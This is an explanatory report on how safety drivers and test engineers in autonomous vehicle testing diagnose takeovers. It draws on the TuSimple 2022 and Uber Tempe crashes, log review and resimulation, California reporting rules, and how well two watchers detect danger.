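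The consortium recommends keeping injected faults off public roads. It suggests that trainees may begin public-road training in the second seat or as observers, to watch how the driver works and how the crew communicates. That way, a future driver learns what the engineer can and cannot see on the screen.

Truck crews can swap roles less freely than the car crews Axios described in 2018. Most of Waymo's technicians did not hold a commercial driving licence, so they could not relieve the driver of a heavy truck. Torc's job listing for the second seat likewise requires only an ordinary licence, plus a safety conductor certificate. Torc trains its drivers and conductors in classrooms, on closed courses and on public roads, and the training includes simulated system failures.

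Two people certified separately may still work poorly together, so a company could test them as a pair on a track by injecting a fault that appears only on the engineer's screen. The trainer could see how long the engineer takes to speak, whether the driver understands, and how soon the driver has control.

### The TuSimple crash of April 2022

On 6 April 2022, a TuSimple truck on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, swerved left at about 65 mph and hit a concrete barrier. A safety driver and a test engineer were on board, and nobody was hurt. According to TuSimple's report to NHTSA, quoted in Land Line's *TuSimple incident prompts lawsuit* (2022), the two crew members had tried to engage the automated driving system before its computer had been initialised. The vehicle control unit steered left, and the driver steered back too late to keep the left front tyre off the barrier.

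According to an internal company report seen by The Wall Street Journal (*Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple*, 2022), the truck swerved because someone in the cab had not properly rebooted the system, which then carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. The system should have erased that command.

TuSimple's public statements do not distinguish the driver's mistakes from the engineer's. FreightWaves' *TuSimple sees no change in business model in wake of safety probe* reports that the chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, blamed both a test driver and a safety engineer for trying to return to automated driving too early. Land Line describes a video in which the driver reaches over to engage the system. That fits the routine in WBUR's *Take a ride in a robot semi-truck*, a radio report that aired five days before the crash. The driver pressed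 the button to start automated driving, and the engineer in the passenger seat read the data from the computer.

The driver was responsible for engaging the system and recovering control, while the engineer was better placed to see whether the computer was ready. It is unclear from these accounts whose job it was to confirm that, or whether the engineer's screen showed the problem. Having two people on board did not help, because both went ahead without checking that the system was ready before the driver engaged it.

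The software also should not have engaged. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told The Wall Street Journal that a safety driver should never be able to engage a system that isn't working properly. They also said the truck should have ignored commands even a few hundredths of a second old, and should not have been able to turn so sharply at 65 mph. After the crash, TuSimple changed the system so that nobody could engage it unless it was fully functional. A former engineer at the company called the change long overdue.

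Other developers show the crew whether the system is ready. Kodiak's dashboard light has separate signals for "not ready to engage" and "ready to engage". Aurora's light bar, which both crew members can see, is white when the system is not ready, blue when it is ready, green when it is driving and red when the driver must take over. A sound also signals a failed attempt to engage. The crew can miss a light, so it does not replace software that blocks the command. The crew could add some protection with a spoken check in which the engineer must read "ready" from the screen and the driver must confirm the light before pressing the button.

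The Wall Street Journal also reported that TuSimple's safety drivers had complained before about the steering wheel. Turning it was supposed to switch off the automated driving system, but people familiar with the matter said that it did not always do so and that managers dismissed the complaints. TuSimple said that it actively sought and reviewed employees' concerns. The newspaper does not link this fault to the crash, but a driver who is responsible for every takeover needs a steering wheel that reliably switches the system off. Crew members also need managers to act on their reports and colleagues in the cab to listen to them.

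FreightWaves reported that TuSimple at first blamed human error but later acknowledged that its computer system and the safety driver were both responsible. In March 2023, TuSimple (2023) announced that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking companies, had closed its investigation without a penalty.

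## Diagnosing a takeover inside the vehicle

For about a minute after a takeover, the details are fresh and the crew can often still see what caused it. The engineer uses that time to record what the system was doing and to ask the driver why they intervened. Few experiments have examined how test crews do this, so most of the evidence for a good procedure comes from studies of ordinary drivers and laboratory studies of witnesses.

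### The minute around a takeover

The engineer starts diagnosing a takeover before it happens, because the display keeps changing afterwards. While the system drives, the engineer watches the objects it has detected, the paths it predicts for them, and the path it plans for the vehicle. If the door of a parked van swings open ahead, the engineer needs to know whether the screen showed the van, whether it showed the door, and whether the planned path left enough room. When the driver takes over, the engineer presses a button to mark the time and types a few words, such as "van yes, door no".

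The engineer then stays silent until the vehicle is stable, because taking control does not immediately end the danger. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 16,446 takeovers by people using driver assistance in ordinary driving. In 2,031 of the analysed cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 percent of those, the margin before a collision shrank further in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. The median conflict took about 2.1 seconds to resolve, and roughly a quarter lasted more than five seconds.

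Trained safety drivers may recover faster, but the engineer can't be sure when the driver has attention to spare. The crew could agree that the engineer stays silent until the driver says "stable", except to warn of a new hazard.

The engineer's first question should be open, such as "Why did you take over?", because a question like "Was it the van door?" suggests an answer. Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a similar routine in *NARRATE*, with 35 people driving manually on public roads in Brisbane. An engineer in the back seat tagged events as they happened, and a researcher in the front asked for reasons only after the driver had finished the manoeuvre and it was safe to talk. The engineer marked 861 of the 2,050 events in the final data (42 percent) for discussion after the drive because talking about them on the road was unsafe or impractical. A test crew should expect to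 postpone many of its questions too.

In interviews after the drive, the researchers asked the drivers what they had done, why, what they had perceived, and what could have happened otherwise. The last question would be especially useful after a takeover, because the answer could show whether the driver expected a collision or only wanted more room.

Finally, the engineer completes the tag, which should have separate fields for the driver's reason, what the screen showed and the engineer's own guess at the cause. If the engineer writes only "late braking for van", all three are mixed together and a developer can't tell which parts the engineer saw. SAE International advises test organisations to report unexpected behaviour accurately and consistently so that they can find the root cause later. To report consistently, every crew has to use the same categories.

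### Classifying the cause

*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* explains that researchers had to build their own categories for the causes of disengagements because California did not require uniform terms. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) sorted the state's reports for 2023 and found that in more than half, the vehicle's decisions departed from expected safe behaviour. It then divided this broad group into causes such as perception, prediction, planning, maps and hardware, with a mixed category for takeovers that involved several events.

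A crew can start with eight categories, four of which follow the stages of a typical automated driving system. Perception identifies the objects around the vehicle, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path and speed, and control turns the plan into steering and braking.

| Category | What went wrong | What the crew might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The system missed, misplaced or misidentified something | The van is on the screen, but its open door is not |
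| Prediction | The system expected the wrong movement | A cyclist is about to swing out around the door, but the predicted path goes straight on |
| Planning | The system chose a poor path or speed | The screen shows the door, but the planned path passes too close to it |
| Control | The vehicle did not follow a reasonable plan | The planned path bends around the door, but the car goes straight |
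| Map | The map was wrong, or the system misjudged its own position | The planned path uses a lane that roadworks have closed |
| Hardware | A sensor, computer or other part failed | A camera image freezes |
| Driver's precaution | Nothing yet, as far as the crew could tell | The driver wanted more room |
| Outside event | Nothing in the system | An aggressive driver makes it unwise to continue |

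When more than one category fits, the engineer should record the earliest stage that looked wrong, then the later ones. In the Tempe crash, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system classified Elaine Herzberg at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, which was a perception error. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It then planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked. Someone who noticed only that the car failed to brake might have tagged "planning", even though perception and prediction had already failed.

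A symptom can also look like a cause. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the example of a takeover for incorrect route planning, which could come from a fault in the planning software or from inaccurate sensor data. California's public reports don't contain enough detail to tell which, but a company could find out from its logs.

Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, classified the safety drivers' interventions in the Las Vegas remote-driving tests from video afterwards. Their categories, such as braking too late for a sign or leaving the lane to the left, describe visible behavior. They suit a study of human drivers' mistakes, but they don't identify whether perception, the map, planning or control was at fault when software leaves a lane.

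The driver's perspective may also bias the choice of category. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) found that when test operators in California started a disengagement, most reports listed the control stage or the operator's discomfort as the cause. When the system started it, planning was the least reliable stage. The difference may be real, since a system can't report a fault it hasn't detected. But a driver can feel a jerk or a swerve and not the wrong prediction that led to it, so an engineer should be wary of choosing "control" based on the driver's description alone.

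The form also needs an "unknown" option. It should include a free-text line about the scene too, because even a correct category is of little use to a developer who can't work out what the vehicle was facing. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) found that most of California's annual reports allow only a limited reconstruction of what happened.

### What only the people on board know

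The driver's reason for taking over is the most valuable information the crew can add. A log can show when the driver braked, but the driver could have done so because they thought the car had failed to detect the door, disliked the gap, or saw a child behind the van. Without an explanation, a developer may spend days looking for a software fault when the driver was just taking a sensible precaution.

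Crew members can also report how the motion felt, as Nvidia's co-pilots did when they entered discomfort ratings. These ratings are useful because sensors measure how hard a car braked, but not whether the braking felt merely firm or made the people inside think they were about to crash.

A camera may miss other road users' signals, or a developer may misread them. A driver waiting to merge might wave the truck on, or meet the safety driver's eye and then edge forward anyway. Chuck Price of TuSimple told Park that merging involves "a lot of social cues", including jockeying for position, and that the company spent a great deal of time teaching its system to handle them. An engineer looking down at a laptop won't see a wave, so the safety driver has to mention it.

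The engineer may have noticed trouble before the driver acted. If the planned path had been cutting across the van's door for three seconds, developers should know that the error was visible that early. The company should also ask why the engineer made no callout, since one might have given the driver three more seconds to respond.

People on board can also investigate straight away, sometimes by driving past the same place again under similar conditions. If the car makes the same mistake, a wrong map or a consistent perception error becomes more likely than a brief sensor fault. A clean pass is weaker evidence, because a fault that appears on one pass in five will be absent from three passes in a row about half the time. If the first pass endangered somebody, the repeat should happen on a test track or in resimulation, not around the public.

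The crew can also change the rest of the test, for example by avoiding a junction, driving manually through roadworks or returning to base. Changing the software is riskier. SAE International's guidance allows software changes during a road test only after a qualified person, such as a development or safety engineer, has judged the risk acceptable. An engineer who has just watched a takeover may want to fix the problem right away, but should not make an untested change from the passenger seat.

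### Uber's ten-second choice

A driver working alone has to give up much of this diagnosis, as Uber's tablet shows. According to the NTSB, the tablet displayed two icons for ten seconds when a driver took over. "Critical" was for potentially hazardous situations, and "Autonomy" was for other takeovers, usually made because the system did something unusual. Drivers were to press one if they could, then pull over or finish the route before reporting the takeover to a supervisor.

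The two icons recorded how serious the takeover was, but not its cause. The driver could also tag an outside event, an unusual action by the system or a problem with equipment in the vehicle. The same "unusual action" tag covered errors in perception, prediction, planning, control and maps. At the end of the shift, the driver attended a debrief, usually 10 to 15 minutes long, that had to cover several hours of driving.

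When Rafaela Vasquez tagged a takeover on the night of the Tempe crash, she re-engaged the system after ten seconds of manual driving. That left her little time to think about what had gone wrong, and nobody was there to ask her about it.

The tablet's brevity was still a sensible choice for someone working alone. In late April 2026, Tesla began demanding more from customers who use its driver assistance, which it calls Full Self-Driving. According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*, a prompt appears after every takeover and stays until the driver chooses "Preference", "Discomfort", "Navigation" or "Critical", or records a voice note. Several owners complained that it distracts them just when they need to watch the road. Some said they tap any option to clear the screen because none of the choices fits, so requiring an answer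 can produce more responses but worse data.

Speech is probably a better use of a lone driver's ten seconds. Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta v11* describes Tesla's earlier, optional version, in which the driver pressed a steering-wheel control and spoke for up to ten seconds without letting go of the wheel. A developer learns far more from "Van door opening, car didn't slow", which takes about three seconds to say, than from "Critical". Speaking still takes some attention, so a lone driver should wait until the road is calm.

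### Immediate and delayed accounts

Drivers who leave their reports until later forget a great deal. Chapman and Underwood's *Forgetting near accidents* (2000) followed 70 people in ordinary driving for a year. It compared reports with later recall for more than 7,000 journeys, with over 400 reported near-accidents, and estimated that drivers failed to report about 80 percent of incidents after a delay. A tag should prevent much of this loss by reminding the driver that something happened.

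A driver won't remember every detail of a takeover. In a laboratory experiment, *Look into my eyes*, witnesses gave an average of 67.5 correct details when questioned after one day, but only 37.1 after six weeks. The number of wrong details hardly changed, at 4.8 and 6.0. By these averages, the share of details that were wrong doubled from about 7 to 14 percent. The experiment did not test delays of less than a day, so it doesn't show how much a driver forgets between a takeover and the end of a shift.

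*NARRATE* addresses that question more directly, because its drivers explained some events in the car and others soon after the drive, with the help of a 15-second video clip. The later explanations were longer, with a median of 19 words compared with 13 in the car. But drivers mentioned something they had noticed more often in the car, in 89 percent of explanations compared with 83 percent later. They mentioned what might happen next about equally often, in 69 percent of explanations in the car and 70 percent later.

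The comparison does not isolate the effect of delay, because the engineer postponed the events that were hard to discuss on the road and the later interviews included video. Still, drivers could explain almost all of the postponed events afterwards. A crew loses little by waiting until it is safe to talk, as long as the engineer has tagged the event and the driver sees the video the same day. When there is time, it is best to record a one-sentence reason in the vehicle and a fuller account at the debrief.

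Fixed prompts can help with the fuller account. *The effect of response modality on witness statements* reviews studies in which people watched a film of a staged crime and described it immediately afterwards. Those who used a structured booklet, with instructions to picture the scene again and report everything, recalled more correct information than those who just wrote down what they remembered. For a test crew, the equivalent is to let the driver answer the open question first, then ask about other road users, the vehicle's motion and what the driver expected to happen.

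### How a live diagnosis goes wrong

The engineer's display simplifies what the system is doing. In Tempe, Uber's system switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times in just over a second, too fast for most people to follow. A display may also leave out objects that the system has detected, so if a van door is missing from the screen, the engineer should write "not on screen" rather than diagnose it as "not detected".

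Even recorded data can leave the cause of a takeover unclear. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 takeovers in which a car was rapidly closing on the vehicle ahead. In 97 of them, the vehicle ahead was clearly visible in the video but was missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. They could not tell whether the fault was in a sensor, the tracking software or the manufacturer's controller. An engineer on board has even less information and only a minute to decide.

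The engineer may also have been looking at the wrong thing. An engineer checking a cyclist on the right of the screen can miss the van on the left, and afterwards assume that the driver braked for the cyclist. Drivers miss things too. In a simulator experiment, *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error*, drivers failed to report one of two oncoming vehicles on 7.4 percent of memory tests, and 14 of the 20 vehicles they left out were motorcycles. The engineer should be free to write "I was watching something else", because that is more useful than a confident guess about the cause of the takeover.

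After one person offers an explanation, the other may start to remember events that fit it. In the laboratory study *Memory conformity: Can eyewitnesses influence each other's memories for an event?*, pairs of witnesses watched different versions of the same event, each containing details missing from the other. Of the witnesses who discussed the event, 71 percent later recalled a detail they had learned only from the conversation. A driver and an engineer are in a similar position, because one has watched the road and the other the screen. If the engineer says that the system never detected the door, the driver may later "remember" taking over because the car showed no sign of detecting it.

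In a related experiment, *Memory conformity: disentangling the steps toward influence during a discussion*, the witness who spoke first was more likely to influence the other. The driver should therefore explain the takeover before the engineer describes the screen. But the driver's account could then influence the engineer, so the engineer needs to type the few words about the screen before asking anything.

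People can also distort their own memories without outside influence. The drivers in the simulator tended to remember oncoming vehicles as closer than they had been. A driver's report that a car was "about to hit us" is good evidence of why they took over, but weaker evidence of where the car was. Similarly, after a takeover, an engineer may mistakenly believe that they expected it. A company could check this by giving the engineer a "concern" button to press whenever the planned path looks wrong, whether or not the driver then takes over. The time stamps would show whether the engineer had noticed a problem before the takeover, and presses with no takeover would show how often the engineer raised a false alarm.

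Some tags will be unusable even when the crew works carefully. Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues discarded 85 of their 2,138 tags, for reasons including accidental or mistimed tags and events the driver could not recall. When a field is blank, a reader can't tell whether the engineer saw nothing unusual or forgot to answer. *Meaning of Missing Values in Eyewitness Recall and Accident Records* describes two analyses that left out accidents with missing entries, which made up 82 and 71 percent of their records. Both found markedly more warning signs per accident than studies that had kept every case. Engineers should therefore enter "none" or "don't know" rather than leave a field blank.

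## Checking the diagnosis against the logs

The engineer has about a minute to work out why a takeover happened. A reviewer at the company's base can replay those few seconds repeatedly and inspect data that the engineer never saw on screen. The log is usually the better evidence of what the software did, but it is much weaker evidence of why the driver acted, so the reviewer also needs the engineer's tag.

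### From the tag to a cause

The reviewer first has to find the start of the takeover. Even a quick engineer presses the tag button slightly after the driver moves, so the reviewer works back from the tag to the first change in the pedals or steering wheel.

The log may also record the switch to manual driving slightly late. Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6 percent of takeovers by braking or steering in ordinary driving, the driver had begun to brake or steer before the system switched off. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds. When the gap is longer, a reviewer could mistake the driver's braking for the software's. In *InterScenes*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded a production car using driver assistance in Shanghai and corrected the takeover times by hand.

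The reviewer also has to start far enough before the takeover. In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retrained driving software in a simulator on takeovers reconstructed from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. The software hardly improved when the training scenes began at the moment of the takeover, because the cause typically came earlier. Tian and colleagues kept the 8 seconds before each takeover and the 12 seconds after it. In the Tempe crash, a clip that began five seconds before impact would have missed the system's first detection of Elaine Herzberg.

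After finding the right stretch of log, the reviewer replays the sensor data alongside the system's internal states, which include the objects it detected, how it classified them, where it expected them to go, and what it planned to do. If a van door is visible in the laser scan but missing from the list of objects, perception failed. If the door is on the list and the planned path runs through it, the reviewer looks at prediction and planning.

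Resimulation can then show whether the vehicle would have coped without the takeover. Rerunning the scene with one error corrected by hand is often more informative, because it tests the suspected cause. If the software brakes in time with the right prediction for the door, the prediction was probably at fault. If it still doesn't brake, there is another fault at a later stage of the software. The reviewer then assigns a cause, using the same categories as the engineer.

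According to Park, engineers at Waymo's trucking arm compared the truck's full data and video with the driver's observations overnight, before the next day's discussion. Test drivers spent hours going through recorded events and had to learn enough engineering vocabulary to explain how they had seen them. Holding the discussion the next day gives the engineers time to study the log while the driver still remembers the event.

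TuSimple also compared its software with human drivers when no takeover had occurred. In what it called shadow testing, a person drove while the software ran without controlling the truck, and the company recorded what the driver did and what the software would have done. This method finds many disagreements at little risk, but it doesn't test how the software handles the results of its own decisions.

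### What the Tempe log showed

The NTSB had Uber play back the recorded data from the Tempe crash and built a timeline from it. The car used radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | What the software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Detected her by radar and estimated her speed |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Detected her by lidar and treated her as a new object |
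| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Discarded her earlier positions |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Used her recent positions |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown, alternating | Next lane and stationary, alternating | Discarded her positions at each change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Discarded her positions again |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Used her recent positions |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
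| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and held back its braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |

A system needs at least two positions to work out which way something is moving. The software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions when it changed her classification, so she often appears in the logs as stationary after a change. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the classification had not changed and the software had some of her earlier positions, but it still predicted her path wrongly because it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. A reviewer who found only the first fault would have missed this second one.

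The log also shows why the car did not brake hard at the end. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. According to the NTSB, the system did not alert the driver when the delay began. An engineer in the car could have seen that it was not braking, but not that the software had detected an emergency and was delaying the braking.

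The car slowed from nearly 45 mph to 40.5 mph in the last few seconds, and someone on board could even have thought it was reacting. The log shows that it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, which the software had decided on 3.6 seconds before impact.

The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a search for fault codes would have found nothing. That is a good reason to have people tag odd behaviour even when every indicator is normal.

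Logs can also show how old the system's information is, which passengers can't judge. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a field experiment with a slow-moving vehicle that recorded the age of the camera image used for each plan. At the first three takeovers, the images were between 1.6 and 2.6 seconds old. In the TuSimple crash of April 2022, a similar record would have shown that the steering command was old.

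Recorded data can mislead too. In the forward video from Tempe, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the collision. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that people could see considerably better than the video suggests. A reviewer who relied on the video might have wrongly excused an inattentive driver. Because of a short communication delay, the log also leaves it unclear whether the final slowdown began before the driver took the wheel.

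### Two simulations of the crash

The Tempe driver did not steer until 0.02 seconds before impact, so the crash shows what the software would have done without a takeover. The two simulations that followed tested whether a different system would have avoided it.

Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed and no longer delayed emergency braking. Uber told the NTSB that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. At 45 mph, the car would then have been about 80 metres away. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of about 2.5 metres per second squared, just over a third of the old software's limit.

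The detection result is fairly strong evidence because the newer software received the same sensor data as the old. Once the simulated car brakes, the recorded data no longer match its position, so the simulator has to estimate what the sensors would have measured. The early braking left a wide margin for errors in those estimates. A bigger concern is that Uber ran the test itself after changing the software with this crash in mind. The result suggests that Uber fixed this case, but it is weak evidence of how the software would have handled other pedestrians.

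Volvo simulated its own collision warning and automatic braking, which Uber had turned off. It tested 20 combinations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. Automatic braking started 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of the 20, even when the driver did not respond. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The assumption about her walking matters because the car often avoided her by slowing enough for her to walk clear. The real video shows her looking towards the car about a second before impact, and if she had stopped in surprise, she might have remained in its path. The braking system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, and the log recorded the car at 43.8 mph 1.5 seconds before impact.

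The 17 successes support the NTSB's view that turning the system off removed a useful layer of protection. They do not mean that the system had an 85 percent chance of saving her, because Volvo chose the variants to cover a range of movements rather than to be equally likely.

### Road users who cannot react

In the simplest form of resimulation, other road users repeat exactly what they did in the log. This works until the simulated car does something the real one did not. Suppose it brakes hard for a van door. The car behind still follows its recorded path and hits it, so the simulator reports a crash that an ordinary driver might have avoided.

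Even when the model includes the other driver's reaction, whether the takeover appears to have prevented a crash depends on the reaction time someone chose. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 mph, 20 metres apart, and brake equally hard. They stop about 4 metres apart if the following driver takes 1.2 seconds to react, but collide if the driver takes 1.8 seconds.

Realistic reactions can also remove the behaviour that caused the takeover, because a simulated driver programmed to be sensible may never make a dangerous cut-in. Zhou and colleagues dealt with this by sometimes replaying the unusual behaviour and sometimes letting the road user react from the point where that behaviour began. Software trained this way passed 82 and 81 percent of test cases in two kinds of scene, compared with 55 and 58 percent for software trained on plain replays. The tests were simulations, so they don't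 show how either version would perform on a road.

Waymo (2020) describes two ways to combine logs and simulation. Developers can run a chosen software version against old logs, which is fast and lets them test many versions. They can also send the software out in a vehicle with an operator on board, and simulate only what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. Waymo considers the second method more credible because the software actually drove most of the distance.

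In both, Waymo models how other people would have responded, using either a single typical response or a range. It acknowledges a fair degree of uncertainty about human behaviour, and more when the model includes pedestrians and cyclists. A range is more useful for reviewing a takeover because it can show that the car would have crashed only if the other driver was unusually slow, while a single typical response would show only "no crash".

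### Sorting takeovers automatically

A large test fleet produces more takeovers than people can review in detail. Zhou and colleagues built a system to pick out those that required a change to the driving software. It learned from past driving where other road users normally go, then checked whether any of them had ended up in a position it rated extremely unlikely. If none had, it classified the takeover as casual and made no change to the software.

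The system correctly classified 92.5 percent of 2,400 casual cases, which were frames from normal driving that the researchers treated as if a driver had taken over. Ignoring anything more than 20 metres away raised the figure to 99.7 percent. In a separate simulation, the researchers put rubbish in the road and had a stand-in driver stop for it. The system correctly classified the driving policy as not at fault in 94.7 percent of 600 frames.

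These figures measure how often the system avoids a false alarm. A system that classified every takeover as casual would score 100 percent on both tests. The better results after retraining suggest that the system often found a relevant cause, but they don't measure how many real causes it missed. The system also looks only for unusual behaviour by other road users. If the test car drifts towards a cyclist who is riding normally, the system could classify the takeover as casual.

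A language model can describe the scene for a reviewer. Tian and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 video frames and the recorded movements of nearby road users, and asked it to describe each encounter. Two people checked the descriptions and accepted 85.2 percent as correct on the road layout, the main other road user and how the encounter developed. They accepted 68.8 percent when the model had the video frames alone. Takeovers made up only 5.9 percent of the encounters, and the test did not assess whether the model could identify causes.

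Asking a model for the cause is riskier, because the wording of the question can rule out the right answer. *CorrectAD* (2025) gives a model video from six cameras and the planned path, and asks whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused a collision. The prompt states that path planning failed. A prompt like this would prevent the model from attributing a takeover to a failed sensor or a cautious driver.

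Sorting by physical danger would also miss some useful takeovers. In the Shanghai data, the median predicted time to collision was about 1 second in takeovers and 3 seconds in ordinary encounters, but some drivers took over while there was still plenty of room. One of them had expected the situation to get worse, which became clear only in an interview. Automatic sorting is therefore better for deciding which takeovers people review first than for discarding the rest. A company should also have people review a random sample of the lowest-ranked takeovers.

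### What companies report to the state

Public reports are a poor substitute for logs. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* examined disengagements that preceded crashes in California and found that 46 percent had "operator precaution" as the cause. That shows that the operator ended automated driving, but not what worried them. Some disengagements in the crash reports were missing from the disengagement reports.

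Software can't recover details that a company never wrote down. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* points out that earlier keyword searches could leave many causes unknown. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* used a program to group the 2023 descriptions by their text, and its author then named each group by hand. Descriptions of the same fault could end up in separate groups if two companies worded them differently.

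The reports also omit faults that never led to a takeover. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns that the reports probably undercount sensor failures, because another sensor may compensate or nobody may notice. A takeover also need not mean that the technology failed. Lee, Nguyen Long and Choi (2025), in *Automated vehicles’ safety*, found that human perceptions, the surroundings and company characteristics also contributed.

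The annual reports California DMV (2026) released in February covered more than 9 million test miles up to November 2025. That April, the DMV adopted rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, that replace the annual count with monthly reports of takeovers prompted by system failures. Monthly reporting starts 120 days after the rules take effect. Companies must give the time, coordinates and cause of each takeover, in language a non-technical person can understand.

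The categories include software, hardware, other road users, weather, construction and loss of communication. Companies don't have to say whether a software problem was in perception, prediction or planning, so the public reports may still be too broad for an engineer. But the state can ask for up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before the event, along with the system's commands and camera footage.

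A company must report a takeover prompted by one of these failures even if its resimulation showed no crash. But the company still has to decide whether a failure prompted the takeover, and the rule doesn't cover takeovers that the driver made only as a precaution. The diagnosis therefore affects what the public learns, and the company has an incentive to choose "precaution" when the evidence is unclear.

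A separate rule on hard braking leaves less to judgement. On roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, companies must report when the system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the vehicle by at least 3 metres per second. They must also report what the system classified as the reason for braking, which can be "no recognized object".

### One takeover, two accounts

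Suppose a test car is passing a parked van at 25 mph when the van's door starts to open. The safety driver brakes and stops before reaching the door. Each disagreement in this invented example could happen in a real review.

| Question | Crew's account | Log and resimulation | Which is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the takeover begin? | 14:32:10, when the engineer pressed the button | The brake pedal moved 1.5 seconds earlier | The log |
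| Did the system detect the door? | Engineer: "Door not on screen" | The system detected it 2.4 seconds before the driver braked, but the display left it out | The log, though the engineer described the screen correctly |
| Was the car slowing? | Driver: "No" | It had lost 1 mph, for a red light further on | The log on speed, the driver on the lack of reaction to the door |
| Why did the driver brake? | "Someone was still pushing the door and hadn't looked round" | A reflection hides the person from the cameras | The driver, who is the only witness |
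| Would the car have hit the door? | Driver: "Yes" | It misses by 40 cm if the door stops half open, as it did in the log, but hits it if the door keeps opening | Uncertain, but the driver's account makes a collision more likely |
| What was the cause? | Engineer's guess: perception | The software expected the door to stay still | The log: prediction |

The engineer guessed the wrong cause but accurately recorded what was on the screen. The tag is still useful because it reveals a second problem: the display leaves out objects the system has detected.

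The driver's account matters most for the resimulation. In the log, the door stops half open just after the test car brakes, but the person opening it may have stopped pushing because they heard the brakes. The driver saw that the person was still pushing and had not noticed the car, so the reviewer should also test a door that opens fully. A reviewer who replays only the logged movement will conclude that the car would have passed safely without the takeover, and may attribute the takeover to caution.

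### Scoring the engineer's diagnoses

A company can check how accurate its engineers' diagnoses are by comparing them with the causes assigned in review. The engineer's diagnosis must be locked before the review starts. The reviewer should first assign a cause from the log alone, then read the crew's account and record whether it changes their answer. If the reviewer and the engineer still disagree, a second reviewer should decide the cause without knowing who proposed which. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, the person who classified the seven takeovers did not know which of two controllers was driving, which run it was or the time of day.

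Suppose an engineer tags 100 takeovers, answers "unknown" for 20 and matches the final cause in 56 of the other 80. That makes 70 percent of the engineer's diagnoses correct. The company should report the 20 unknowns alongside that figure, because an engineer could raise the percentage by diagnosing only the easy cases.

It should also allow for lucky guesses. If half of the 80 takeovers were perception errors, an engineer who always wrote "perception" would be right 50 percent of the time. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

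kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the engineer and the final review each attribute half of the cases to perception, a quarter to prediction and a quarter to planning, they would agree by chance in 37.5 percent of cases. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375), or 0.52. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

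A score of 70 percent on 80 diagnoses has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between engineers mean little. The individual mistakes are more useful for training. An engineer who often writes "perception" when the cause was prediction may need a better display, or may need to learn what the current one leaves out.

The company should score the engineer's observations separately from the guess at the cause, by checking notes such as "door not on screen" against a recording of the display. It should also count how often the crew's account changed the reviewer's first answer and the final review upheld the change. Scoring only the guesses could undervalue an engineer whose guesses are mediocre but who supplies the detail that corrects the log review, and overvalue one who is usually right but only repeats what the log shows.

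## Whether a second watcher catches more failures

The NTSB expects two people to be better than one at noticing danger in time for the driver to take over. Experiments on shared monitoring support this view only under certain conditions, and none of those described below used a test vehicle.

### The arithmetic of two watchers

Suppose one watcher catches 80 percent of dangerous events and misses 20 percent. If a second watcher is equally good and completely independent, both miss the same event only 4 percent of the time (20 percent of 20 percent), so the pair catches 96 percent:

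pair's detection rate = 1 − (first watcher's miss rate × second watcher's miss rate)

Most of this gain disappears if each person relies on the other. If each person's catch rate drops to 60 percent, the pair catches 1 − (0.4 × 0.4), or 84 percent, of failures. If both rates drop below about 55 percent, the pair catches fewer failures than the original lone watcher.

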